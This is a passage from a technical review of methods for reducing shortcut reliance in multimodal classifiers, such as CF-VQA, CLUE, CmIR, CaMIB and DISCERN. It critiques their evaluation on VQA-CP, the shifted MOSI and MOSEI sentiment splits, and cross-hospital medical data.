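| Negative | 2 | 0 | $\log\sigma(2)=-0.13$ | $\log\sigma(2)=-0.13$ | 0 |
| Positive | −1 | 1.5 | $\log\sigma(0.5)=-0.47$ | $\log\sigma(-1)=-1.31$ | 0.84 |

"Negative" has the higher full score, but "positive" scores higher after the subtraction. In this case, any $\tau$ above about 0.29 changes the answer.

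The subtraction can also overcorrect, making the text count as evidence against the class it supports. Because the sigmoid flattens at high values, a class the text already favours gains little from further evidence. Among classes whose multimodal score is above the dummy value, a higher text score therefore lowers the final score. Suppose the multimodal scores were 0.6 for "negative" and 0.4 for "positive", with the text scores unchanged. Both branches would favour "negative", but the differences would be 0.06 and 0.28, so "positive" would win.

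One of Sun and colleagues' examples shows this pattern. Both branches gave "positive" the higher probability, but the subtraction changed the answer to "negative", which was correct. They attribute the correction to removing a spurious correlation, because words such as "example" and "believe" mostly appeared with positive labels in training. But neither branch had favoured "negative", so that answer came from the subtraction itself. Such a reversal helps when the correlation is reversed in the test set, but can do harm otherwise.

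### CF-VQA's results

Niu and colleagues tested CF-VQA on VQA-CP v2, the re-split dataset in which the usual answers to each question type differ between training and test. They also retrained it on the balanced VQA v2. The table shows percentage accuracy for two base networks, UpDown and S-MRL. "Branches only" means training with the extra branches but answering from the combined branch alone.

| Classifier | VQA-CP v2: all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2: all |
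|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL | 37.1 | 41.4 | 12.5 | 41.6 | 63.1 |
| S-MRL, branches only (SUM) | 48.3 | 74.6 | 21.0 | 42.0 | – |
| S-MRL, CF-VQA (SUM) | 55.1 | 90.6 | 21.5 | 45.6 | 60.9 |
| UpDown | 37.7 | 43.2 | 12.5 | 41.7 | 63.5 |
| UpDown, branches only (SUM) | 47.3 | 72.3 | 12.5 | 43.7 | – |
| UpDown, CF-VQA (SUM) | 53.6 | 91.2 | 13.0 | 45.0 | 63.5 |
| UpDown, CF-VQA (HM) | 49.7 | 74.8 | 18.5 | 45.2 | 63.7 |

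The best version gained 18 points on VQA-CP v2, about 11 from training with the extra branches and 7 from the subtraction. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy more than doubled. Accuracy on "other" questions, such as those about colours or objects, rose by four points. The same version lost about two points on VQA v2.

The result depends heavily on the dummy value. When Niu and colleagues let $c$ take a different, freely learned value for each answer, S-MRL with SUM fusion fell to 27.5%. When $c$ followed the answers' frequencies in the training data, it scored 38.1%, about the same as the uncorrected network.

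### High scores from inverted guessing

A rise from 41% to 91% on yes/no questions is weaker evidence than it looks, because random guessing can achieve most of it. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that, for a given question opening, the answer frequencies in VQA-CP's test set are roughly the inverse of those in its training set. If "no" is the usual answer in training, a method that mostly answers "yes" will do well on the test.

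They criticise three common practices. Most methods exploit this known construction, on purpose or by accident. Nearly all use the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. Researchers usually measure in-distribution accuracy after retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are balanced, so inverting their frequencies changes little.

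To show how much these practices can inflate a score, Teney and colleagues built some deliberately simple methods:

- Random guessing draws an answer according to its training frequency for the question's opening.
- Inverted guessing draws answers in proportion to one divided by that frequency.
- Top answer masked takes a trained UpDown network and discards its favourite answer every time.
- The random-image method also shows the network each question with the wrong image, and penalises it for giving the correct answer a high probability.

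They trained every method on VQA-CP and held out 8,000 training questions as an in-distribution test. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | In-distribution: all | In-distribution: yes/no | VQA-CP test: all | VQA-CP test: yes/no | VQA-CP test: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 37.6 | 70.1 | 10.4 | 25.9 | 2.6 |
| Inverted guessing | 24.4 | 55.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 0.0 |
| UpDown | 64.7 | 79.5 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
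| UpDown, top answer masked | 30.9 | 44.1 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 22.3 |
| UpDown, random-image, moderate penalty | 59.3 | 70.7 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 |
| UpDown, random-image, strong penalty | 54.2 | 64.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 44.2 |

Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, without using the image. Discarding a trained network's top answer raised its overall test score. The random-image method with the strong penalty reached 55.4%, slightly above CF-VQA's best result, but its in-distribution accuracy fell by ten points. That loss would have been hard to notice after retraining on VQA v2, where the method's accuracy was 57.2%, less than three points below UpDown's.

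Teney and colleagues think a weak enough penalty may bring a real improvement in generalisation. With the moderate penalty, the random-image method gained two points on "other" questions out-of-distribution but lost about two on the same kind of question in-distribution. The gain is hard to see in the overall score because results on yes/no and number questions changed much more.

They recommend the following for anyone who continues to use VQA-CP:

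- Test the same trained network in-distribution and out-of-distribution, using held-out training questions for the former.
- Concentrate on "other" questions, which are hard to answer by guessing.
- Tune the baselines as carefully as the new method, and average small differences over several training runs.
- Check where an improvement comes from, for example by showing that it grows with the strength of the correction.

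They want new benchmarks to include several kinds and degrees of shift, minimal pairs, and more than one summary score. Researchers still use the old pairing of VQA-CP v2 and VQA v2, as Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do in *QIRL*.

### Whether CF-VQA inverts its answers

In their supplement, Niu and colleagues followed one of these recommendations by reporting accuracy on 8,000 held-out training questions. Their best version on VQA-CP, S-MRL with SUM fusion, scored 66.2% on the yes/no questions in this in-distribution set and 90.6% on those in the reversed test. A classifier that had only stopped relying on the question's wording should do about equally well on both. The 24-point gap suggests that the model was partly inverting the training frequencies.

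UpDown with HM fusion is more convincing. Its yes/no accuracy was 79.1% in-distribution and 74.8% on the reversed test. Over all questions, it scored 65.5% in-distribution, about the same as the 64.7% of Teney and colleagues' plain UpDown. On VQA-CP, it scored about 11 points higher than that network. This version appears to reduce reliance on the wording with little loss of in-distribution accuracy, though it had the lowest VQA-CP score of the three CF-VQA versions in the table above.

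Other test sets show how far such gains depend on the reversal. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022), Si, Meng and colleagues list CF-VQA among the methods affected by all three practices, although the supplement partly answers the complaint about retraining. They built nine out-of-distribution test sets, each aimed at a different shortcut, such as a keyword, an object or a combination of the two. Following *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020), they kept the training distribution unchanged and collected questions whose answers are rare for their group.

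They did not test CF-VQA on these sets, but they tested the two methods most similar to it, RUBi and a version of Learned-Mixin. RUBi raised S-MRL's accuracy on VQA-CP from 37.2% to 48.1%, but lowered its average over the nine sets from 42.7% to 38.7%. Learned-Mixin raised UpDown's accuracy on VQA-CP from 41.6% to 52.0%, but lowered its average from 46.8% to 45.9%. On the set most similar to VQA-CP, which targets the question's opening, Learned-Mixin gained one point and RUBi lost more than five. RUBi also lost the most on Dancette and colleagues' natural counterexamples.

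The choice of validation data can decide whether a method seems to work. Si and colleagues tested SSL, which trains on mismatched questions and images. It improved the UpDown model by 0.2 points on average when they picked the best training epoch using the out-of-distribution test sets, but made it 1.2 points worse when they picked the epoch using in-distribution validation data. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021) likewise reports that such methods are highly sensitive to the data used for tuning.

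A similar problem has appeared with contrastive decoding, which subtracts a large model's output for a distorted input from its output for the real one. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examines it on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects a picture shows. Whether the subtraction helped depended on which way the model's answers were already skewed. On one part of POPE, a contrastive method raised the share of "yes" answers from 39% to 46%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another, the share rose from 54% to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

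### CLUE and the shifted sentiment data

Sun and colleagues had no reversed test set for opinion videos, so they made one from MOSI and one from MOSEI. MOSI has 2,199 clips from 93 videos, and MOSEI has about ten times as many clips. They used simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a bad one to avoid getting stuck:

1. Split the data at random into an in-distribution part and an OOD part.
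2. For every word, compute how often it occurs with each sentiment label in either part, and compare the gap between the parts with a chosen target.
3. Swap some examples at random. Keep the swap if it brings the gaps closer to the target, and occasionally keep one that does not.
4. Repeat, accepting fewer bad swaps as the search goes on. Then divide the in-distribution part at random into training, validation and test sets.

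The resulting shift strongly affects the text. On the task of separating MOSEI's negative clips from all others, CLUE's text model, trained without the multimodal loss, scored 80.3% on the in-distribution test and 65.5% on the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. The next table gives the OOD accuracy (%) of three sentiment networks, with and without CLUE, on negative versus positive clips.

| Network | MOSEI: alone | MOSEI: with CLUE | MOSI: alone | MOSI: with CLUE |
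|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAG-BERT | 76.41 | 80.51 | 77.28 | 78.65 |
| MISA | 76.45 | 78.77 | 77.39 | 79.17 |
| Self-MM | 74.50 | 79.48 | 78.12 | 79.94 |

CLUE does better in all six comparisons. The gains on MOSEI are more reliable because its OOD set has 330 videos. The MOSI set has only 12, or roughly 280 clips if those videos are of typical length, so a gain of 1.4 to 1.8 points amounts to four or five clips. Clips from the same video also share a speaker and a topic, which further weakens the evidence. Later work nevertheless compares methods on the MOSI set.

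CLUE also trains the networks to choose a class, whereas the original versions predict a sentiment score as a number. On MOSEI's in-distribution test, where CLUE subtracts nothing, it improved the three networks by 0.8 to 2.3 points at classifying clips as negative or non-negative. The OOD gains on the same measure were 2.7 to 3.8 points, so part of the OOD improvement may come from the new training objective. Sun and colleagues removed the loss terms one at a time, but they did not report the OOD accuracy of the full score without the subtraction.

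The most serious objection to CLUE concerns its evaluation. CLUE predicts from the full score on in-distribution tests and from the subtracted score on OOD tests, so someone has to specify which kind of test it is. In the report's running example, suppose the text branch has learned the telltale word and the multimodal branch the stable cue. The full score is right 85% of the time before the shift and 10% after it, while the subtracted score is right 75% of the time in both cases. CLUE's procedure would report 85% and 75%, a combination that neither score achieves alone. A content filter in use has no information about whether slang has changed, so it would have to use one score for all posts.

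Choosing $\tau$, the strength of the subtraction, raises the same difficulty. Sun and colleagues chose their settings by the multimodal network's output on in-distribution validation data. That output does not depend on $\tau$, so they could not have used it to choose $\tau$. Using the accuracy of the final score on the same data would not help either, because a shortcut is still useful there and a small $\tau$ would tend to give the highest accuracy.

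### Sound evidence in the direct effect

The subtraction treats whatever the text predicts by itself as a shortcut, but much of it may be valid evidence. A caption that contains an explicit threat is harmful beside any picture, and "I hated every minute" is negative in almost any tone of voice. Sun and colleagues accept that text is too informative to discard, and they expect the multimodal branch to keep the valid evidence in it, because a smile or an excited voice can direct the network to the word "great" and away from "movie". The loss does not guarantee this. If the text branch learns "great" first, training puts less pressure on the multimodal branch to learn it, and the subtraction removes valid evidence.

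The data split makes this hard to check. The search behind it shifts which labels accompany words, treating neutral words like "movie" the same as opinion words like "great". A method can therefore improve on the OOD set by relying less on all words, including those that express the speaker's opinion.

Niu and colleagues distinguish two parts of a question's influence. The bad part links bananas to "yellow" whatever the picture shows, while the good part limits the answers to "what color" questions to colours. They argue that discarding the question branch, as RUBi does, loses the good part, and that the total indirect effect keeps it because the question is present in both terms of the subtraction. Their modification of RUBi shows how. RUBi's fused score is $z_k\,\sigma(z_q)$, so the subtraction gives

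$$TIE=(z_k-c)\,\sigma(z_q)$$

If the question rules an answer out, $\sigma(z_q)$ is close to zero and the answer gets almost no credit, even if it matches the picture well. This change raised RUBi's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 47.1% to 54.7% and lowered it on VQA v2 from 61.2% to 60.5%. However, accuracy on "other" questions, where narrowing down the answers should help most, fell from 43.2% to 42.0%.

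The indirect effect can contain shortcuts too. The combined branch receives the question as well as the image, so it can also learn the link between bananas and "yellow". Subtracting the question's direct effect also does not target rules that pair a word with an object, the most common kind that Dancette and colleagues found in VQA v2.

### Blending the full and subtracted scores

Niu later addressed the loss of in-distribution accuracy. Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, concede that methods of this kind, CF-VQA included, suit only applications where the test distribution is known in advance. Their remedy, IntroD, trains a plain network to imitate a mixture of both worlds:

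1. Train CF-VQA or a similar method, and compute its full and its subtracted prediction for every training example.
2. Compare the losses of the two predictions. If the full prediction fits the label much better, the question alone probably gave the answer away.
3. Build a training target from the true label and the subtracted prediction. The label's weight is $\ell_{full}/(\ell_{full}+\ell_{sub})$, where $\ell$ is the loss, so examples that the question gives away rely more on the subtracted prediction.
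4. Train an ordinary network, without extra branches, on these targets.

The new network uses the same rule for every input, so users don't need to specify which test an input comes from. With CF-VQA as the teacher, it scored 55.2% on VQA-CP v2 and 63.4% on VQA v2, compared with 55.1% and 60.9% for CF-VQA. The weighting of the two predictions in the target matters, since simply averaging them gave only 50.7% on VQA-CP v2.

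The VQA v2 figure again comes from retraining on balanced data. On held-out questions from VQA-CP's own training set, IntroD raised CF-VQA's accuracy from 57.9% to 60.0%. With IntroD, yes/no accuracy was 66.8% on these questions and 90.8% on the reversed test, so the gap that suggests inversion is as large as before.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, trace the drop in in-distribution accuracy to the training stage. Their method trains a biased model first, then trains the main model mostly on the examples the biased model gets wrong. If the biased model confidently solves a large share of the examples, the main model hardly trains on them and may never learn some labels properly. They therefore train the main model on all examples at first and gradually shift the emphasis to the hard ones.

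IntroD also avoids computing a counterfactual at test time. This step takes little computation in CF-VQA and CLUE, where a stored value replaces the output of the large branch. It takes more in large multimodal language models without a separate text branch, which have to process the altered input as well. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025), which tests such models on sarcasm and sentiment, reports that inference takes about twice the normal computation with one counterfactual and three times with two. A variant that uses counterfactuals only during training adds no computation at inference.

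## Separating causal from spurious features inside the network

CF-VQA and CLUE work only if someone specifies the misleading modality in advance. A newer group of methods drops that requirement and assumes that any modality may mix valid evidence with surface cues. An encoder splits the representation into a part the designers call causal or invariant and a part they call spurious. The classifier predicts from the causal part, and extra loss terms keep the two parts separate.

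Labelling a part causal does not ensure that it holds only causal features. Some term in the loss has to move the telltale word into the spurious part while keeping the stable cue in the causal part, even though both cues predict the label in training. Most of these methods train on a single pool of data, so they have no second website on which the word has a different relationship to the label.

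### The four losses of CmIR

Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, developed CmIR for detecting sentiment, humour and sarcasm in videos. Ordinary encoders first turn the text, audio and video frames into one vector each, $X_m$ for modality $m$. A further small encoder maps each vector to an invariant part $Z_m^{inv}$ and a spurious part $Z_m^{spu}$. Training minimises

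$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{pred}+\sum_m\big(\lambda_1 R_{inv}^{(m)}+\lambda_2 R_{dec}^{(m)}+\lambda_3 R_{rec}^{(m)}\big)$$

1. The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ is the error of a head that receives only the invariant parts, joined end to end.
2. The invariance loss $R_{inv}$ penalises changes in the invariant part from one environment to another.
3. The decorrelation loss $R_{dec}$ penalises linear correlation between the two parts.
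4. The reconstruction loss $R_{rec}$ is the squared error of a decoder that rebuilds $X_m$ from both parts, so that the split does not lose information.

The datasets do not record environments, so Mai and Han create artificial ones by adding random noise to the features:

$$\tilde X_m^{(e)}=X_m+e\,\alpha\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),\quad e=1,\dots,K$$

On the shifted version of MOSI they use $\alpha=0.1$ and $K=4$, which gives noise strengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Together with the original, each vector then has five versions, and the invariance loss adds up the distances between the invariant parts over all ten pairs:

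$$R_{inv}^{(m)}=\sum_{e_1\neq e_2}\big\lVert Z_m^{inv,(e_1)}-Z_m^{inv,(e_2)}\big\rVert_1$$

IRM compares label probabilities across environments, while CmIR compares the features of the same clip. CmIR's comparison is stricter because identical features always lead to identical predictions. Mai and Han also tried comparing predictions, which gave 90.1% accuracy on ordinary MOSI, about the same as the 89.6% from the version they adopted.

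The decorrelation loss replaces mutual information, which is hard to compute. Mai and Han acknowledge that it is a weaker substitute. For example, a number drawn with equal probability from −1, 0 and 1 has no linear correlation with its square, even though it determines the square.

### Noise as a stand-in for a new environment

Adding noise to a clip does not change which words go with which label. In the worked example, IRM could reject the word because its accuracy differed between the two websites, but it does not differ that way between noisy copies of a single pool. Suppose the text vector holds each cue as a number, +1 or −1. Noise of strength 0.4 reverses the sign of either number in about 0.6% of cases, so the word's accuracy falls from 85% to 84.6% and the stable cue's from 75% to 74.7%. The invariance loss therefore does not favour the stable cue.

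If the encoder records the stable cue more weakly, as +0.2 or −0.2, the same noise reverses its sign 31% of the time and lowers its accuracy to about 60%. A representation that has to resist noise will then rely more on the word than on the stable cue.

Requiring consistency under noise is also a common way to regularise a network. If the encoder only multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, adding noise $n$ changes the output by $Wn$ for every clip, so the invariance loss amounts to a penalty on large weights. In a deeper encoder, the penalty also depends on the clip, but still not on the label.

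One of Mai and Han's own tests gives reason to doubt that the simulated environments help. They varied the noise level $\alpha$ over eight powers of ten, from 0.0000001 to 1, and accuracy on the shifted MOSI data stayed between 82.8% and 84.6%. Noise of 0.0000001 is about the size of the rounding error in a number near 1 stored in the usual 32 bits, so it can hardly imitate a new speaker or topic. Accuracy was only 79.7% at a still lower noise level, which Mai and Han attribute to a lack of diverse environments. But reducing noise that is already negligible should not lower accuracy by three points, so chance may explain much of that drop.

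In another test, on MOSEI, Mai and Han trained new predictors on each part separately. Accuracy for sentiment was 87.8% with the invariant part and 62.8% with the spurious part, exactly the score for calling every clip positive. Predictions from the spurious part had a correlation of 0.001 with the true scores, but the spurious part was much better than the invariant part for estimating how much noise had gone into the features.

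Mai and Han take this as confirmation that the split works, and it does separate the added noise from the sentiment. But a part that predicts nothing about sentiment on in-distribution data cannot contain many shortcuts, at least in a form the new predictor could use. Since the reconstruction loss penalizes discarding information, any shortcuts are probably still in the invariant part.

The paper acknowledges that feature noise may not capture the complexity of real distribution shifts and suggests using data from several real environments in future work.

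### What the theorems take for granted

The robustness theorem, one of three in CmIR, states that a predictor using the invariant parts has a lower worst-case error than one using the raw features. Its first assumption is that the invariant parts have the same relation to the label in every possible environment, including those in the test. Training is supposed to produce this property, but the theorem does not show that adding noise produces it.

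The proof also needs a condition that the theorem's statement leaves out. The raw-feature predictor's error must vary enough between test environments to outweigh the information lost in the split and the invariant predictor's estimation error. As in the earlier causal theory, the shift has to be large. Mai and Han say that the condition typically holds in practice.

The first theorem has a more basic gap. Its conclusion requires that the representation for which the label's relation to the features differs least between environments has a difference of zero, but the smallest achievable difference may be above zero. Even a difference of zero would not prove that the features are causal. As with IRM, a representation that carries no information also gives a difference of zero when label frequencies are the same in every environment.

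### Borrowed causal terms in CaMIB and MMCI

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding*, split the representation after fusion instead of splitting each modality. Their method, CaMIB, trains as follows:

1. Compress each modality with an information bottleneck, a loss that rewards a representation for predicting the label and penalises other information about the input.
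2. Fuse the results into one representation $Z$. A small network gives every element a mask value $c$ between 0 and 1. The causal part is $Z_c=c\odot Z$ and the shortcut part is $Z_s=(1-c)\odot Z$, where $\odot$ multiplies element by element.
3. Predict the label from $Z_c$, and penalise predictions from $Z_s$ that differ from a uniform guess.
4. Compute a vector $V$ from all modalities with a self-attention layer, and penalise the distance $\lVert Z_c-V\rVert^2$.
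5. Add the shortcut part of another, randomly chosen clip to $Z_c$, and train the network to predict the first clip's label from the sum.

Jiang and colleagues call $V$ an instrumental variable. In statistics, an instrumental variable changes the suspected cause, shares no hidden causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. A lottery that decides which patients are offered a drug is an example. $V$ lacks this independence because the network computes it from the same clip as $Z_c$, and a surface cue in the clip can influence both. Jiang and colleagues argue that attention strengthens the causal features because those features reduce the loss, but a shortcut also reduces the loss on the training data.

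They call the last step backdoor adjustment. This is a standard method for removing the influence of a known confounder. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention*, start their own method, MMCI, from its formula:

$$P(Y\mid do(M))=\sum_z P(Y\mid M,z)\,P(z)$$

Here $do(M)$ means setting $M$ by intervention, and $z$ runs over the values of the confounder. Suppose half the clips come from film critics, of whom 80% smile, and half from dissatisfied customers, of whom 20% smile. Among the critics, 70% of clips with a smile and 60% of those without are positive. Among the customers, the shares are 40% and 30%. Overall, 64% of clips with a smile and 36% of those without are positive, a gap of 28 points. The formula gives both groups equal weight whether or not the speaker smiles, so the shares become 55% and 45%, and the gap shrinks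 to the ten points found within each group.

This calculation requires a record of who belongs to which group, which MMCI lacks. Its confounder covers speaker identity, topic, background colours, frequent words and anything else that biases the data, and Jiang and colleagues state that it is unobserved. They use learned shortcut features in its place. MMCI turns each clip into a graph with links within and between modalities, and gives each link one attention weight for causal features and another for shortcut features. It then stores shortcut features from many clips and combines samples of them with the causal features of the current clip. These samples replace the groups in the formula.

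| Term | Meaning in causal inference | Operation in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A data source with its own distribution | A copy of the features with a set amount of noise (CmIR) |
| Instrumental variable | A variable that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause | A self-attention output that the causal part has to match (CaMIB) |
| Confounder | A variable that influences both features and label | Whatever the network places in its shortcut part (CaMIB, MMCI) |
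| Backdoor adjustment | Averaging over the values of a known confounder | Pairing one clip's causal part with other clips' shortcut parts (CaMIB, MMCI) |

Random pairing removes a shortcut if the network has already put it in the shortcut part. When the telltale word is in that part, swapping the part between posts makes the word predict the correct label only half the time, so the classifier learns to ignore it. But if the network has put the word in the causal part, the word stays with its post's label through every swap and still predicts it correctly 85% of the time.

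CaMIB's other losses encourage the wrong assignment. The bottleneck keeps the word because it predicts the label. The prediction loss rewards having the word in the causal part, and the uniformity loss penalises having it in the shortcut part. When Jiang and colleagues removed the uniformity loss, accuracy on ordinary MOSI fell less than with any other removal. They attribute this to the shortcut part containing little information about the label to begin with. This is the opposite of what one would expect if that part stored shortcuts, and the same is true of CmIR's spurious part.

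### Accuracy on the shifted MOSI data

All three methods did well on the MOSI split that Sun and colleagues built, in which words correlate with different sentiments in the test set than in the training set. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the two-class task is negative versus positive, without neutral clips. The MMCI and CaMIB scores come from the CaMIB paper, and the rest come from Mai and Han.

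| Method | Causal component | Two classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-MM | No | 78.1 | 40.3 |
| CLUE | Yes | 79.9 | 41.8 |
| ITHP | No | 81.3 | 41.3 |
| KAN-MCP | No | 81.5 | 41.8 |
| MulDeF | Yes | 81.5 | 42.9 |
| GEAR | Yes | 82.1 | – |
| MMCI | Yes | 83.3 | 44.5 |
| CaMIB | Yes | 84.4 | 45.0 |
| CmIR | Yes | 84.4 | 48.5 |

ITHP, an information-bottleneck method with no causal component, beats CLUE by 1.4 points, and KAN-MCP, also non-causal, ties with MulDeF. A method's rank therefore depends on more than its causal component. The text encoder is likely one factor. CLUE's score comes from adding its subtraction step to Self-MM, an older network, whereas ITHP, CaMIB and CmIR use DeBERTa, a more recent pretrained language model. This makes ITHP the fairer comparison for CaMIB and CmIR, the two leading methods, which beat it by about three points.

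The test set has at most about 280 clips, so a three-point difference is eight or nine clips, and CmIR's lead over GEAR is six or seven. Mai and Han averaged CmIR's scores over five training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not from the small test set. Their significance tests against ITHP used only the ordinary MOSI and MOSEI data. The two papers also report different seven-class accuracies for ITHP, 41.3% and 43.0%. Mai is an author of all three new methods, so there is no independent replication here either.

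Mai and Han chose their settings on in-distribution validation data. They did not choose the noise strength by test score, since $\alpha=1$ would have scored higher, at 84.6%. In this respect, CmIR's result is more credible than many on VQA-CP.

To find out which losses matter, they removed them one at a time, but on the ordinary MOSI test:

| Version | Two classes (%) | Seven classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
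| Raw features, no split | 85.8 | 46.3 |
| Without invariance loss | 86.7 | 45.7 |
| Without decorrelation loss | 86.9 | 45.7 |
| Without reconstruction loss | 88.1 | 47.7 |
| Full CmIR | 89.6 | 49.8 |

Each loss improves the results, and the full method gains 3.8 points over the raw features. But giving up a useful shortcut should lower in-distribution accuracy, as it did when Grunenwald and colleagues trained with IRM. A gain on data where the shortcuts still work is more typical of a regulariser that reduces overfitting. Such a gain could also arise if the shortcuts were too weak to matter on the ordinary test, or if the model had learned them in place of better cues during training.

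The best evidence for the causal explanation is that the models' advantage grows when the data shift. CmIR leads ITHP by 1.1 points on the ordinary test and by 3.1 on the shifted one, and CaMIB's lead grows from 1.6 to 3.2. But better regularisation could have the same effect, since an overfitted network tends to lose more accuracy when the data change. On the shifted data, Mai and Han varied the weights of the losses instead of removing them. Lowering the weight of the invariance loss reduced accuracy most, but it never fell below 81%, about the level of ITHP.

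A more direct test would add the same noise as plain data augmentation, without the split, and compare the results on the shifted data. CmIR's other robustness results fit the regularisation account at least as well. When Mai and Han mixed Gaussian noise into the features during training and testing, CmIR averaged 87.0% on MOSI over seven noise levels, against 85.7% for the next best method. It also led by 86.7% to 86.2% when the test noise was of a different kind. The invariance loss trains for consistency under noise, which is a different property from ignoring a misleading word.

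### Medical data and real hospitals

Medical records provide real environments because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and routines. Which tests a patient had can also predict the outcome, giving a model a shortcut. *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with CaD, which adjusts for patterns of missing modalities and splits the features into causal and biased branches.

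Unlike CmIR and CaMIB, CaD trains its biased branch on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn. The branch's loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the correct label and $q=0.7$. This loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by $p^q$. An example with $p=0.9$ keeps 93% of its gradient, while one with $p=0.1$ keeps 20%, so the branch concentrates on easy cues. The assumption fails if the causal features are easier to learn than the shortcuts.

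Adding CaD to MUSE, a network for incomplete records, raised its AUROC from 0.900 to 0.928 for predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, a hospital database. But Zhu and colleagues trained and tested each model on data from the same database, and in some tests removed modalities artificially, so their results do not show whether CaD helps at a new hospital.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, test transfer between hospitals. They focus on enrolment, or how patients are selected for a dataset. If a study enrols old patients with Alzheimer's disease and young healthy people, brain scans and memory tests both reflect age, so agreement between modalities can strengthen the shortcut of using age to predict disease.

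DISCERN interprets each measurement relative to the patient's background. In a toy example, disease $S$ and age group $B$ are each +1 or −1, and a measurement equals $S+B$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If $B$ matches $S$ in 90% of source patients and 10% of target patients, predicting disease from age alone is wrong for 10% of source patients and 90% of target patients. Subtracting $B$ from the measurement and predicting disease from the sign of the result is wrong only 2.3% of the time in both groups. Age helps interpret the measurement here, although it is not evidence of disease.

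In the full method, nobody has to name age as the problem. DISCERN compares at least three source cohorts and estimates a statistic $U$ from the ways in which patients in the same disease state differ between them. The evidence for state $s$ over a reference state 0 is then

$$T_s(z)=\log\frac{p(z\mid s)}{p(z\mid 0)}-\log\frac{p(U(z)\mid s)}{p(U(z)\mid 0)}$$

where $z$ is the patient's representation. Like CLUE, this subtracts one source of evidence from the total, but differences between real cohorts determine what to subtract. The guarantee assumes that measurement procedures stay fixed and that the representation follows a particular mixture of normal distributions.

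Zhu and colleagues trained DISCERN to predict in-hospital deaths using eICU, a database covering many hospitals, and tested it on MIMIC-IV, whose patients come from one hospital. They then trained it on MIMIC-IV and tested it on eICU. The table gives AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1. The last three rows use a different base network.

| Method | eICU to MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV to eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Matched ERM | 0.782 | 0.777 |
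| DISCERN without the subtraction | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| DISCERN | 0.818 | 0.812 |
| ERM, early fusion | 0.808 | 0.783 |
| ERM, late fusion | 0.793 | 0.792 |
| SWAD-style weight averaging | 0.820 | 0.790 |

Within the same network, the subtraction adds about 0.03 in both directions. This comparison is more informative than any on MOSI, but the matched ERM network is weak. Plain early fusion beats it by 0.026 on MIMIC-IV. Weight averaging, which combines a network's weights from many training steps and involves no causal model, slightly beats DISCERN there. On eICU, DISCERN is 0.020 ahead of the best alternative. Zhu and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had inspected some of the target data during earlier development. In a separate test on older patients with suspected Alzheimer's disease, an earlier version of DISCERN scored 0.711, while early-fusion ERM scored 0.738.

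The simulations raise doubts about why DISCERN does better on the hospital data. When the link between enrolment and disease was reversed and the network received the true underlying variables as input, the subtraction raised the AUROC for the hidden disease state from 0.043 to 0.883. Correcting in a random direction did little. When the network had to learn those variables from the modalities, the AUROC was only 0.118, and predictions of the recorded outcome were no better than with ERM. Unlike the simulated model, the hospital model learns its representation together with the outcome labels, but nobody can check whether the correction worked there because the true disease state can't be observed in hospital data.

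## Changing the training data to break the correlation

Most of the methods described so far train on data in which the surface cue predicts the label, and use an extra loss or branch to stop the classifier from relying on it. A more direct approach is to change the data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Using the cue then doesn't reduce the loss that ordinary ERM minimises.

Suppose an editor copies every training post in the worked example, deleting the telltale word from the copy if it is present and inserting it if it is absent. The label stays the same, because the word does not determine it. The word predicts the label correctly on 85% of the originals and 15% of the copies, so it is correct half the time across the enlarged dataset. Its log-odds fall from 1.73 to $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$, while those of the stable cue stay at 1.10. The best classifier for the enlarged dataset therefore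 relies on the stable cue and scores 75% both before and after the shift.

The copies remove the word's advantage in training, whereas a penalty such as IRM's has to outweigh it. The copies also add information that the original posts lack. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes this point with a linear model, in which a classifier trained only on the original examples cannot distinguish robust features from spurious ones because both relate to the label in a similar way. When an editor changes the word but keeps the label, the edited copy shows that the word is a spurious feature.

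Editing only some of the posts weakens the cue without removing it. If a coin toss decides whether each post in one half of the data contains the word, and the other half is unchanged, the word still predicts the correct label 67.5% of the time, with log-odds of 0.73. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves that when a linear classifier's cues are independent given the label, each cue's weight is proportional to its log-odds. A fully randomised cue therefore gets a weight of zero.

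An editor can also change the content so that the label flips, while leaving the word unchanged. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, apply both kinds of edit to images, using human annotations such as bounding boxes to mark the part that determines the label. The benign confounders in the Hateful Memes dataset are label-flipping edits.

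### Text edited by hand

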